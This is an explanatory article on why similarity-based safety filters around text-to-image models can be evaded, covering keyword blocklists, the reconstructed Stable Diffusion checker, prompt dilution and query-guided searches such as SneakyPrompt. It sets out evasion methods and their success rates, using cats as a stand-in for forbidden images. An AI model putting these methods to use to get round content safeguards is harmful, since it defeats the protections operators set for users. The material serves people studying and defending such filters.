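# Why prompt filters based on similarity to forbidden concepts can be evaded by small rewordings

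## How a filter compares a prompt with a list of forbidden concepts

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Companies that run these models put safety filters around them. One common kind of filter turns the prompt into a list of numbers, measures how close that list is to the list for each forbidden concept, and blocks the prompt if it is too close to any of them. Small rewordings can get past such a filter because they can change the prompt's closeness to the forbidden concepts more than they change the picture, which depends on how the model interprets all the words together.

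Suppose a company bans pictures of cats, which stand in here for the sexual or violent images that real filters target. A user enters a prompt describing a cat, and the filter blocks it. The user then rewords the prompt, which slightly lowers its measured similarity to "cat", and the filter lets it through. A different part of the system determines whether the resulting image contains a cat.

### From prompt to picture

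The prompt first goes to a text encoder, a network that splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each position. Many studies of filters use the open-source model Stable Diffusion. In version 1.4, the encoder produces 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, according to *SafeGuider* (2025), which presents a filter for that encoder.

The whole table goes on to the generator, the part of the system that makes the image. *Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that starts from random noise. At each step, a network uses the text vectors to predict how much of the current state is noise, and the system subtracts part of that noise. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into pixels. The text influences the image through cross-attention, which *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion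 Models* (2021), the paper behind Stable Diffusion, added to generators of this type. Roughly, each patch of the unfinished image takes its own weighted mix of the token vectors, so one patch can draw mostly on "cat" and its neighbour on "sofa".

Some newer systems run the prompt through a language model first. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, built one in which a language model expands the user's request into a long structured description, inferring plausible details that the user left out, and the generator works from that description. In such a system, a filter that examines only what the user typed would examine a different text from the one used to generate the picture.

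Designers can place a check at several points along this path:

- **On the prompt.** The simplest check is a keyword blocklist, which blocks any prompt that contains a listed word. The one in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a safety benchmark, has about 20 terms for most categories and 440 for company logos. Similarity filters also sit here, but they work on the encoder's output.
- **Inside the generator.** A detector can examine the half-made image, or the network's internal activity, and stop the run. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, stopped flagged runs after 15 of 50 steps, which saved 61 to 72 percent of the generation time.
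- **On the finished image.** *EDGE-Shield* (2026) credits this position with a real advantage, that the check does not depend on how the user worded the request. The price is that the system has already done the work of drawing.

Large services combine several checks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks the request against policy before it reaches the generator, and a monitor that examines all text and images going in and then the picture coming out. A reworded prompt that passes the first check must still pass the others.

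### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector that represents a text or an image, placed so that related items tend to lie close together. The embeddings in this field come mostly from CLIP, a pair of encoders, one for text and one for images. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the pair on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 matching pairs. It raised the similarity between the text and image in each pair and lowered the similarity for every other combination of text and image in the batch, more than a billion in all.

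The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Write f(p) for the embedding of a prompt p and f(c) for the embedding of a concept c. Then

S(p, c) = f(p) · f(c) / (‖f(p)‖ ‖f(c)‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, so the cosine depends only on direction. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Many implementations scale every embedding to length 1 beforehand, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine, as the survey *Generative Models* (2026) notes. This is why Zhang and colleagues can write the similarity as a plain dot product.

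A filter that uses CLIP's single vector for a text depends on what that vector contains. CLIP takes the vector from a marker at the end of the text and projects it into the space that texts and images share. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion's generator receives the whole sequence of vectors, while CLIP's similarity score uses only the one at the end. In "a cat asleep on a pile of old newspapers", most of the words have nothing to do with cats, yet all of them can affect that one vector. In *Latent Guard*, Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) argue that ordinary text encoders are weak at spotting a concept inside a sentence because the other words influence the result.

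CLIP's training compares texts with images, never with other texts. Two captions end up close together only because both are close to similar images. A filter that compares a prompt with the word "cat" therefore relies on a distance that CLIP's training did not directly optimize. That distance may still be usable, but the measurements below are not encouraging.

### The pairwise rule

Let C be the list of forbidden concepts and τ (tau) a threshold that the designer picks. A pairwise similarity filter computes S(p, c) for every c in C and applies one rule:

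block p if the largest S(p, c) over all c in C is greater than τ; otherwise accept it.

Zhang and colleagues criticise this design and propose one that compares the prompt with whole sets of examples. They print the inequality the other way round, so that the filter discards a prompt whose similarity falls below τ. That would be right if S were a distance, but they also describe attackers pushing the similarity just under τ to get through, which works only if the filter blocks prompts above τ. Liu and colleagues state the rule correctly in both forms. In their diagram, the filter blocks a prompt if at least one cosine similarity exceeds the threshold, and in their equation, a prompt is safe if every cosine distance is at or above a threshold. Distance is usually defined as one minus similarity, so a similarity threshold of 0.30 is a distance threshold of 0.70.

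For example, a filter might use τ = 0.30 and a list of three concepts, with "cat" second. If a prompt scores 0.12, 0.34 and 0.21, the filter blocks it because the largest score, 0.34, is above 0.30. If someone then rewords the prompt so that the "cat" score falls to 0.29 and the other two don't change, the largest score is below 0.30 and the prompt passes. The rewording increases the angle between the prompt and "cat" from about 70 degrees to about 73, which is just past the threshold of 72.5.

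A change of 0.05 in one number has reversed the filter's decision. The rule treats 0.29 like any other score below τ, however close it is. Because only the largest score counts, a prompt that scored 0.29 on all three concepts would pass as easily as one that scored zero on all three. Adding concepts to the list doesn't fix this. A new concept can raise the largest score but never lower it, so with τ fixed, each addition can only block more prompts, including harmless ones.

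### What counts as evasion

Getting a prompt accepted is easy if the picture doesn't matter. Replace "cat" with "teapot" and the filter has no objection, but the result is a teapot, and the filter has done its job. Evasion needs two things to hold together:

1. the filter accepts the prompt, and
2. the image still shows the forbidden thing.

Zhang and colleagues formally describe an attack as a search for the wording that best keeps the original intention, provided that the filter lets it pass and the change stays within a set size. The filter's decision depends on one similarity score per concept, while the generator's output depends on its table of token vectors and many rounds of noise removal. A rewording evades the filter when it moves the score across τ and leaves the generator's output roughly unchanged.

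Studies of filters measure evasion in different ways, and the results can differ greatly, so it matters which rate a paper reports. The *bypass rate* is the share of reworded prompts that the filter accepts, whatever image results. The *attack success rate* is the share that pass every check and still produce the forbidden image. OpenAI's system card shows how far such counts can differ. The company ran its full set of checks on prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For one of the two models in the release, 77.0 percent of the prompts led to a safe image, the checks blocked 21.9 percent, and 1.09 percent led to a forbidden image that would have reached the user. The attacker's success rate is therefore about 78 percent if every unblocked prompt counts as a success, but about 1 percent if only forbidden images count. These figures don't show how a similarity filter would perform, because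 the checks rely on language models rather than cosine scores and the prompts came from a fixed set.

### Where to put the threshold

A filter can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a harmless prompt that it blocks, and a miss is a prompt for a forbidden image that it accepts. Lowering τ only adds to the prompts that the filter blocks, so it can remove misses but also create false alarms. For example, lowering τ from 0.30 to 0.28 blocks the reworded cat prompt, which scored 0.29. It would also block "an empty cat basket beside a fireplace", which describes a scene without a cat, if that prompt too scored 0.29. Raising τ has the opposite effect. A threshold can avoid both errors only if every forbidden prompt scores higher than every harmless one, and real scores overlap.

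The overlap between the scores of safe and unsafe prompts does not depend on τ. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Liu and colleagues measured the AUC of a pairwise filter on plain CLIP embeddings. It was 0.697 when the unsafe prompts named the forbidden concept outright, 0.587 when synonyms replaced the name, and 0.504 when text found by an optimisation procedure replaced it. On a separate collection of prompts the AUC was 0.299, which means that unsafe prompts usually scored lower than safe ones, so adjusting τ could help very little.

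As Li and colleagues point out, a good AUC does not determine how many harmless prompts a filter will block. Someone still has to choose τ, usually by running the filter on known harmless prompts and setting τ so that the filter blocks a tolerable share of them. To compare detectors fairly, Li and colleagues fixed that share at 5 percent for every detector, or at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts. Latent Guard, the filter from Liu and colleagues, trains its own comparison instead of using CLIP's unchanged. At that setting, it caught on average only 40 to 43 percent of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator.

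The 5 percent false-alarm rate holds only for harmless prompts like the ones used to set it. On 1,600 harmless prompts that resemble forbidden requests, as in the cat-basket example, Li and colleagues found that Latent Guard blocked 14 to 16 percent and an ordinary text classifier blocked 38 percent. A stated false-alarm rate therefore means little without a description of the harmless prompts used to measure it.

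The same trade-off appears in complete products. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five image systems on harmless but suspicious-looking prompts and on harmful counterparts. Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings). The systems run different filters, so this comparison doesn't show the effect of moving τ on one filter. The closest case in the data is DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model tested through both its programming interface and the ChatGPT website. The researchers suspect that both versions used the same filters, with a stricter policy on the website. Refusals of harmful prompts rose from 57 percent on the interface to 76 percent on the website, and refusals of harmless ones rose from 18.5 to 52 percent.

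The trade-off is worse for some filters than for others, though. Through the programming interface, DALL-E 3 refused more harmful prompts than Google's Imagen 3 (57 against 49 percent) and fewer harmless ones (18.5 against 29 percent). Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL-E 3's text filter, which uses a language model. A score that better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones can reduce both kinds of error at once, which adjusting τ cannot do.

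Even a low rate of false alarms blocks many harmless requests on a large service. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with its tools. If each image came from one request, a filter that wrongly blocked one harmless request in a thousand would turn away about 4 million a week. Operators therefore have a strong reason to keep τ high, but a high τ lets more forbidden prompts pass after only a small edit.

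## Word lists and the first similarity thresholds, 2022

A keyword blocklist checks whether a prompt contains any listed word, so it needs no embeddings, similarity score or threshold. If the list includes "cat" but not "kitten", the filter blocks "a cat on a sofa" but allows "a kitten on a sofa".

The designer still has to decide what counts as containing a word. A filter that looks for the letters c-a-t anywhere will catch "cats" and "tomcat", but it will also block "vacation", "education" and "delicate". A filter that accepts only whole words avoids those errors but needs a separate entry for every plural. Early testers ran into this problem with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI opened to a small group in April 2022. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) describes a test about the children's game tug-of-war that the researchers had to drop, apparently because the filter found "war" in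 the name. Some filters also look for combinations of words. DALL-E 2 blocked a request for "a pig with the head of a sheep". OpenAI said that "pig" and "head" together had probably set off a filter against bullying, according to The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022).

### Why services used word lists anyway

A blocklist costs little to run because checking a prompt takes almost no computing and happens before the generator starts. An operator can also ban a word within hours of seeing a new problem. In The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023), Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, said a company could remove or rebalance sexualised images in the training data, before or during training, but that this takes a lot of money and time. Instead, he said, "They lock down the prompts", which produces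 "tons of false positives and tons of false negatives".

The companies presented the lists as provisional. When Midjourney, another popular image service, banned a set of words about the reproductive system, PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) described the ban as temporary. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, told The Intercept that a replacement being tested would not rely on "banned words". But image services continued to block prompts. *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) tested five image models with 161 prompts, most of them for realistic pictures of people, and found that models blocked the prompt more often than they withheld a finished picture.

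Midjourney's list shows what Howe meant by false positives. It banned "placenta" and "fallopian tubes" but allowed "liver" and "kidney". Julia Rockwell, a clinical data analyst, discovered the ban while trying to make a picture of a placenta for a friend who studies the organ.

Midjourney told users which word it had banned, but DALL-E 2 did not. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes a July 2022 request to DALL-E 2 for a crucified pope as painted by Francis Bacon, who was known for his paintings of popes. The user learned only that the request "may not" follow the content policy. Naming the banned word helps innocent users rephrase, but it also shows people who want to evade the filter exactly what to change.

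### Why a list never covers everything

Rockwell later got past Midjourney's word list by using a different standard spelling of a banned medical term. The Intercept's reporter did the same, and also described a banned subject without using the banned word for it. The resulting pictures included wounds and nudity, although Midjourney's rules forbade nudity. Both users had asked for something medical, but their prompts still evaded the filter and produced forbidden content.

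An operator can respond by adding more words, but this takes considerable work even for a single concept. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) describes a word list for finding captions that mention children, so that developers can remove the captioned images from training data. The researchers collected synonyms from four dictionaries and added alternative spellings and misspellings that occurred in the data. They also had to separate words that refer only to a child from words with other meanings. A list for "cat" would have the same difficulty, since "kitten" is a safe entry but "tabby" is also a kind of silk and "tom" is also a man's name.

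Catching misspellings involves a similar trade-off. The researchers looked for words within a Levenshtein distance of one or two from a listed word, meaning that adding, removing or replacing one or two letters turns one word into the other. This works tolerably for long words, but a distance of one from "cat" already includes "car", "hat" and "coat".

Covering more languages requires more entries, and some of those entries match harmless words in another language. The French for "cat" is "chat", so a list that blocks "cat" in both languages also blocks every English prompt about people having a chat. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, found that DALL-E 2 relied on blocklists and that the safeguards of its successor, DALL-E 3, still had gaps in less common languages.

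Descriptions are the hardest case to filter, because every word in them can be harmless. An experiment with harmless subjects suggests how well an image model can work from a description alone. In *Evaluating a Synthetic Image Dataset Generated with Stable Diffusion*, Stöckl (2022) used the definitions of 26,204 nouns from WordNet, a dictionary database, as prompts. The prompt for dogs described a domesticated member of the genus Canis, probably descended from the wolf, without using the word "dog". Stöckl made ten pictures per noun and ran an image classifier on the pictures for 861 of the nouns. The classifier correctly recognised at least one picture for 73 percent of those nouns, and on average it recognised about four of the ten.

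A model can often draw a thing that the prompt never names, though less accurately. The classifier recognised fewer than three in ten animal pictures, which was worse than average, and it recognised none for 162 of the 376 animal classes. Some of those failures may be the classifier's, and many of the animals were obscure species. Still, a description that avoids the name often produces a different picture from the one intended, which gives a blocklist a little unplanned protection.

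OpenAI's 2022 system card for DALL-E 2 already discussed "visual synonyms", prompts for things that look like what the filter blocks. The company wrote that a proper remedy would need prompt classifiers trained on the content that prompts produce, as well as on explicit words. In October 2023, OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* still listed blocklists as a safeguard and visual synonyms as a weakness of prompt classifiers.

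### Matching meaning instead of spelling

Similarity thresholds seemed to free operators from having to foresee every wording of a forbidden concept. If an encoder places "cat", "kitten" and "a small purring animal with whiskers" close together, one entry can cover all three. *Backdooring Textual Inversion for Concept Censorship* (2023) presents a method that blocks words a publisher lists one by one, and raises the concern that the list could grow long. It suggests that a future version could let the publisher name a whole subject, on the assumption that the embeddings of synonyms form a cluster.

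Even if synonyms cluster together, a filter also needs harmless prompts to fall outside the cluster, which the clustering does not guarantee. Nor can we tell from a cluster of single words where a sentence will fall when only one of its words belongs to the cluster.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The best-documented early filter of this kind came with Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI released to the public in August 2022. The filter had no documentation at first, but Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design from the public code and described it in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*.

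The checker compares the finished image with the forbidden concepts. It never looks at the prompt. The arithmetic is nevertheless that of the pairwise rule, with the image's embedding in place of the prompt's:

1. The generator makes a picture, and CLIP's image encoder turns it into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. The checker computes the cosine similarity between that vector and 17 stored vectors, each the CLIP text embedding of a forbidden word or phrase.
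3. Each concept has its own threshold, between 0.18 and 0.22. If any similarity exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black image.

CLIP was trained to compare pictures with texts, as this filter does, but the filter's thresholds are low. A cosine of 0.19 corresponds to an angle of 79 degrees, so a picture can trigger the filter even when its vector is nearly at right angles to the concept's.

There is also a second tier. Before it checks the 17 concepts, the checker compares the image with three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. A match doesn't block the image, but it lowers all 17 thresholds by 0.01. In symbols, the checker blocks an image x if

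S(x, cᵢ) > τᵢ − δ for at least one concept cᵢ,

where δ is 0.01 after a special-care match and 0 otherwise. (The paper's appendix prints the two values of δ the other way round, but its main text is clear that a match makes the filter stricter.) Suppose "cat" were a forbidden concept with a threshold of 0.20 and "kitten" a special-care concept. A picture that scored 0.195 on "cat" would normally pass. If it also matched "kitten", the threshold would fall to 0.19 and the checker would block it. The adjustment is worth about half a degree of angle, so it can only change the outcome for pictures that were already very close to the line.

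### What the reconstruction revealed

Stable Diffusion's developers published the forbidden concepts as vectors rather than words. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to spare users the explicit terms. But the encoder was public, so anyone could check a guessed word against the stored vectors. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly. Their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95 to the stored vectors.

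A plain list that surfaced after the paper's release confirmed the results and supplied the missing entries. The guess that scored 0.93 had "person" where the real entry had "child". The two phrases were almost the same by CLIP's measure, although the difference between them is enormous for a safety policy.

All 17 concepts concerned sex and nudity. None covered violence or gore, and when the researchers generated violent images, the checker let them through. The second tier could not help, since it only tightens the thresholds for the same 17 concepts. The failure came mostly from the choice of concepts rather than from cosine similarity. A similarity filter can catch concepts close to those on its list, but not a kind of harm far from all of them. Because the list was hidden, developers who built products on Stable Diffusion could not easily notice the omission and add their own filter.

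The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of 15 attempts. When they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. Fifteen attempts give only a rough rate, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. All the blocked examples shown in the paper crossed the threshold for "nsfw" (not safe for work), and some were also close to "uncensored" and "18+". People attach these labels to material online, but the labels don't name anything visible in a picture. CLIP may have learned which pictures tend to appear near such labels, which is different from learning what nudity looks like.

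In a broader count, the checker blacked out 4,620 of Stöckl's 262,040 dictionary pictures, or 1.76 percent. Not all of these were false alarms, because the dictionary contains some vulgar words, but they included at least some pictures for "system clock." The checker also missed some sexual images.

The owner of a word list can trace its mistakes, such as flagging "tug-of-war" because it contains "war". With a similarity filter, the owner can see which concept scored too high but often not why.

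### Dilution

Rando and colleagues also found a general weakness in the checker, which they called prompt dilution. When a prompt mixes forbidden details with many others, the image's embedding reflects all of them, and its similarity to any single forbidden concept falls. One diluted prompt produced explicit images that passed the checker about half the time. An attacker can use this method without knowing the forbidden list or running the automated searches that later studies used.

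A toy model shows why the similarity falls. Suppose the embedding v of a text with n words is the average of n word vectors, each of length 1 and at right angles to all the others. Let c be the vector for "cat", which appears once.

The dot product of v and c is 1/n, because "cat" contributes 1/n and every other word contributes nothing. The length of v follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The average consists of n perpendicular pieces, each of length 1/n, so

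‖v‖ = √(n × 1/n²) = 1/√n.

Since c has length 1, the cosine is

S(v, c) = (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n.

With the threshold of 0.30 from the earlier example, the filter behaves like this:

| Words in the prompt | Similarity to "cat" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | blocked |
| 4 | 0.500 | blocked |
| 11 | 0.302 | blocked |
| 12 | 0.289 | accepted |
| 25 | 0.200 | accepted |

The twelfth word can be anything unrelated to cats. In general, the filter accepts every prompt longer than 1/τ² words, which is 11.1 here. A user who likes detailed descriptions would evade the filter without meaning to.

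Most of the drop in similarity comes with the first few added words. Going from one word to two lowers it by 0.29, while going from 11 to 12 lowers it by only 0.013. At ordinary prompt lengths, τ therefore has to separate scores that differ very little. Repeating a word raises its similarity to the prompt, so if two of the 12 words are "cat", the score is 2/√14, or 0.53, and the filter easily blocks the prompt.

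Diluting a prompt evades the filter only if the generator still draws the cat, and the generators of 2022 were fairly good at including everything a prompt named. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* reports that when a caption named only two or three objects, the system almost always showed all of them. *Creative Explorations with DALL-E 2* (2022) describes a similar result for a prompt with more elements, though the system often mixed them up, for example by giving a woman robot arms. The extra words also don't have to add objects, since most of a 12-word prompt can describe the light, the furniture or the style of painting.

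### Where real encoders differ from the toy model

In the toy model, a harmless prompt scores exactly zero, so the designer could easily fix this by lowering τ to 0.11. A single "cat" in a prompt that filled all 77 positions of Stable Diffusion's encoder would score 0.114 and still be caught. Real word vectors are not at right angles, and even unrelated texts usually score above zero. "Whiskers" and "purring" raise the similarity to "cat", and "basket" and "sofa" raise it to a lesser degree. Added detail therefore lowers the score towards the level of ordinary harmless prompts, and a threshold set below that level would block nearly everything.

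CLIP doesn't take a plain average either. Adding "the" should lower similarity much less than adding "volcano", and a striking word may keep most of its weight in a long sentence. Context can also change what a word contributes, as with "cat" in "cat burglar". A concept's share of the embedding still tends to shrink as other content is added, but the exact switch between 11 and 12 words is specific to the toy model.

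Stable Diffusion's checker scores the generated picture, so extra words in the prompt lower the score only if the generator draws something in response. The size and prominence of the cat probably matter more than the number of words.

Rando and colleagues suggested three remedies but tested none of them: cutting the image into parts and checking each one separately, retraining CLIP to give explicit content more weight, and adding a filter on the prompt. The toy model shows why checking parts could work. If 12 perpendicular parts are split into three groups of four, the group with the cat scores 1/√4, or 0.50, well above the threshold. But each part checked also gives a harmless picture another chance to exceed one of the 17 thresholds, so the designer may have to raise them again to keep false alarms down.

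## The filter as a boundary that can be found by asking, 2023

Prompt dilution requires no knowledge of the filter, but a user can also see which prompts the filter blocks or accepts and use those results to choose the next wording. Researchers had studied this kind of search against spam filters since the 2000s. In *SneakyPrompt*, Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023) applied it to image models and found that it often succeeded within a few dozen attempts. The geometry of embeddings helps explain why.

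### Caps on a sphere

If all embeddings have length 1, they lie on the surface of a sphere. The embeddings within a given angle of "cat" form a cap, like the part of the globe north of some latitude. With τ = 0.30, the cap reaches 72.5 degrees from its centre, and the filter blocks every prompt whose embedding falls inside it. Each forbidden concept has its own cap, and the filter blocks the union of the caps. The edge of that union is the filter's *decision boundary*, the surface that separates blocked from accepted inputs.

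A cap this wide would cover 35 percent of a globe's surface, but on a sphere in 768 dimensions it covers only about one part in 10¹⁷, because almost every direction is nearly at right angles to "cat". Real embeddings don't spread evenly over the sphere, so a much larger share of real prompts falls inside the cap. Even so, leaving the cap is easy unless the picture must still show a cat.

Prompts with the same meaning can have different embeddings, so requests for a cat on a sofa occupy a region of the embedding space. If the caps cover this whole region, the filter blocks every rewording. Otherwise, a wording whose embedding falls outside the caps evades the filter, provided the generator still draws the cat. A designer can lower τ to widen the caps until they cover the region, but the filter will then raise more false alarms.

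### How small the margin is

The cat prompt that scored 0.34 lies 70.1 degrees from "cat", so the shortest way out of the cap is a turn of 2.4 degrees. The turned vector has a cosine of 0.999 with the original. The two are almost identical by the filter's own measure, even though the turn moves the vector from inside the cap to its edge.

That figure applies only to a turn pointing directly away from "cat". In general, if the embedding turns by an angle φ, its score becomes

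0.34 cos φ − 0.94 a sin φ,

where a is 1 for a turn directly away from "cat" and 0 for a turn sideways. With a = 1, the score reaches 0.30 at 2.4 degrees. With a = 0, it takes 28 degrees. In 768 dimensions a random turn is nearly always close to sideways, so a blind change has to be roughly ten times as large as a well-aimed one, and it is more likely to lose the cat along the way. This is why it helps a user to learn which direction leads out.

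Text is discrete, so a writer can't turn a prompt's vector by an exact angle. In the previous section's toy model, replacing one word of a 12-word prompt keeps 11 of the 12 perpendicular vectors, so the cosine between the old and new prompts is 11/12, a turn of 24 degrees. Real synonyms have similar vectors, so swapping them produces smaller turns. A margin of 2.4 degrees means that the filter's boundary is close, but there may be no usable text just beyond it.

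On the other hand, there are many possible texts. With a vocabulary of 10,000 common words, a writer can replace a given word in nearly 10,000 ways and a given pair of words in nearly 100 million. Most of the results will be nonsense or will describe something else, but the writer needs only one that falls outside the caps and still produces a cat.

### What yes-or-no answers reveal

Suppose a blocked embedding and an accepted embedding are 60 degrees apart, and someone could test any point on the arc between them. They first test the midpoint. Whatever the result, one half of the arc now has a blocked end and an accepted end, so the boundary must cross that half. They then test the middle of that half, and repeat. Ten tests narrow the crossing down to 1/1024 of the arc, or about 0.06 degrees, without access to the filter's scores. If the arc passes through several caps, this method finds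 one of the crossings, which may not be the nearest.

In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) studied how well an attacker can use such answers to evade a classifier with small changes to a message. The attacker starts with one blocked example and one accepted example, and measures each message's distance from the one they would ideally send. For a spammer, this distance could be the number of words altered. The attacker tries to find an accepted message whose distance is close to the minimum, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially (as a fixed power) with the size of the problem.

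They began with linear classifiers, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight, add the results and block the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. A similarity filter with one forbidden concept is a linear classifier when embeddings have length 1. Its features are the coordinates of the prompt's embedding, its weights are the coordinates of the concept's embedding, and its threshold is τ.

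When features can take any value, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade the filter with a change as close to the smallest possible as they like. The attacker finds the boundary along one feature by repeatedly halving the search range, then recovers the filter's weights by measuring how much each other feature must change to cross it. For a one-concept filter, the weights are the forbidden concept's embedding, so the attacker would also learn which concept is forbidden.

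The result is different when each feature is a yes or a no, such as whether a message contains a given word. Working out whether a particular feature can ever change the answer is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Even so, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker who weights all changes equally can efficiently find an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, without finding out how the filter works.

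A keyword blocklist is easier still: n queries are enough to determine which of n candidate words are on the list.

A test on email supported the theory. Lowd and Meek trained two spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages and gave a simulated attacker a list of either 1,000 or 23,000 English words to add or remove. In the typical successful run, the attacker changed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and word list. The number of words changed was within 17 percent of the minimum over half the time, and never more than 50 percent above it. But the attack took many queries, with medians ranging from 9,000 to 261,000. In 16 percent of runs against one filter and 28 percent against the other, the attacker never found a first word that made a difference.

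### Why evading can take fewer queries than reconstructing

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory beyond flat boundaries. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, so a ball is convex but a ring is not. A classifier is *convex-inducing* if either the set of inputs it blocks or the set it accepts is convex.

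A pairwise similarity filter almost fits the theory. For vectors of length 1, each concept on the list makes one flat cut through space, and the points on the accepted side of every cut form a convex set. In the theory, however, the attacker can test any point, including points inside the sphere, while embeddings lie only on its surface.

The method is easiest to follow when the blocked set is convex. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes to each coordinate, the points within distance C of the original form a diamond-shaped body with two corners per coordinate. If the filter blocks all the corners, convexity guarantees that it blocks the whole diamond, so any evading point must be farther away than C. If the filter accepts a corner, the attacker has an evading point at distance C. Either way, the attacker can narrow the range of possible values for the smallest evading distance and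 repeat the test with a new C.

This search leaves most of the boundary unexplored because evading a filter requires only one accepted point close to the original. Reconstructing the filter would require locating its entire boundary, and for convex sets in general, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Many filters may fit the answers received so far, but someone trying to evade the filter doesn't need to know which one the operator is using if all of them would accept that point.

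An "efficient" method in these theorems can still need a great many queries. With one forbidden concept and 768 dimensions, ten rounds of halving take up to about 7,700 queries. With a longer list, where only the accepted set is convex, Nelson and colleagues' bound grows with the fifth power of the dimension, and 768⁵ is about 270 trillion. They also proved that some cases have no efficient method. If the blocked set can be any convex set and the size of a change is measured by straight-line distance, finding a change guaranteed to be at most twice the smallest possible size takes more than 10⁴⁷ queries in 768 dimensions in the worst case.

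### Where text breaks the theorems' conditions

Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows which features the filter uses, can test any combination of them, and faces a fixed filter that always gives the same answer to the same input. They acknowledge that real attackers would struggle to meet these conditions.

The assumption that an attacker can test any point fails for prompts, because most points on the sphere are not the embedding of any text, and finding a text for a chosen point is hard. The operator may also keep the encoder secret. A filter on the prompt usually gives consistent results, but a checker on the finished picture may not, because the generator produces a different picture each time. Finally, a sum of coordinate changes is the wrong way to measure a rewording, because it doesn't measure how much the picture changes, which is what a user who wants a cat cares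 about.

The theorems therefore guarantee neither a quick search against a prompt filter nor a slow one. Their large numbers apply to an attacker who doesn't know at the start which changes matter and wants a nearly minimal one. An attacker who knows the language and will accept any recognisable cat has a much easier task.

### SneakyPrompt

Yang and colleagues applied the idea of a searchable boundary to image models in a paper published at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They treat any safety filter, whether it examines the prompt, the picture or both, as a yes-or-no classifier with a decision boundary in the space of text embeddings. Prompts with similar meanings form a ball in that space, and the boundary cuts through the ball. Their program starts with a blocked prompt and uses the service's answers to search for a wording in the part of the ball that the filter accepts.

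To show this without offensive pictures, Yang and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion's safety checker to block cats and dogs and placed it after DALL-E 2. Their program found prompts that no longer named the animal but still produced pictures of it, and the checker let the pictures through. In a larger experiment with a classifier trained to recognise animals, they report a bypass rate of 99 percent, after about 17 queries on average.

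The main experiment used 200 prompts for sexual, violent or otherwise disturbing images. It was an *adaptive test*, which optimises prompts against the filter under test, unlike a *fixed test*, which uses adversarial prompts made in advance. Across six filters on Stable Diffusion, including the animal classifier, the average bypass rate was 96 percent and the average search took fewer than 15 queries. Against DALL-E 2's own filter, whose design was secret, the bypass rate was 57 percent after about 24 queries on average. Earlier methods had bypass rates between 0 and 1 percent against that filter.

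Yang and colleagues assessed the pictures separately from the bypass rates, using a score that compares two collections of images and is lower when they are more alike. Compared with real images of the forbidden kind, pictures from the original prompts scored 113 and unrelated pictures of cats and dogs scored 299. Pictures from the reworded prompts scored 132 for Stable Diffusion's built-in checker and 187 for DALL-E 2. The forbidden content mostly survived, but less completely on DALL-E 2. Because the score compares whole collections, it doesn't measure how many individual attempts succeeded.

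The filters' internal scores fit the geometric picture. Yang and colleagues rescaled them so that each filter blocked anything above 0.5. For Stable Diffusion's checker, the average score fell from 0.546 before rewording to 0.441 after it, so most of the originals must have been close to the threshold already. A trained text classifier gave the originals a much higher average score, 0.976, which fell to 0.482 after rewording. The similarity between the original prompt and the resulting picture hardly changed, going from 0.298 to between 0.267 and 0.289 depending on the filter. However, this similarity is also measured with CLIP, so it shares some of the filters' weaknesses.

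Feedback made the search much shorter. Against Stable Diffusion's checker, a brute-force search also reached a 100 percent bypass rate, but it took 1,094 queries on average, while the guided search took fewer than ten. The program could also do some of its work on a public text encoder, without sending anything to the service. This, along with the fact that SneakyPrompt doesn't look for the smallest possible change, explains much of why it didn't need the thousands of queries used in the spam experiment.

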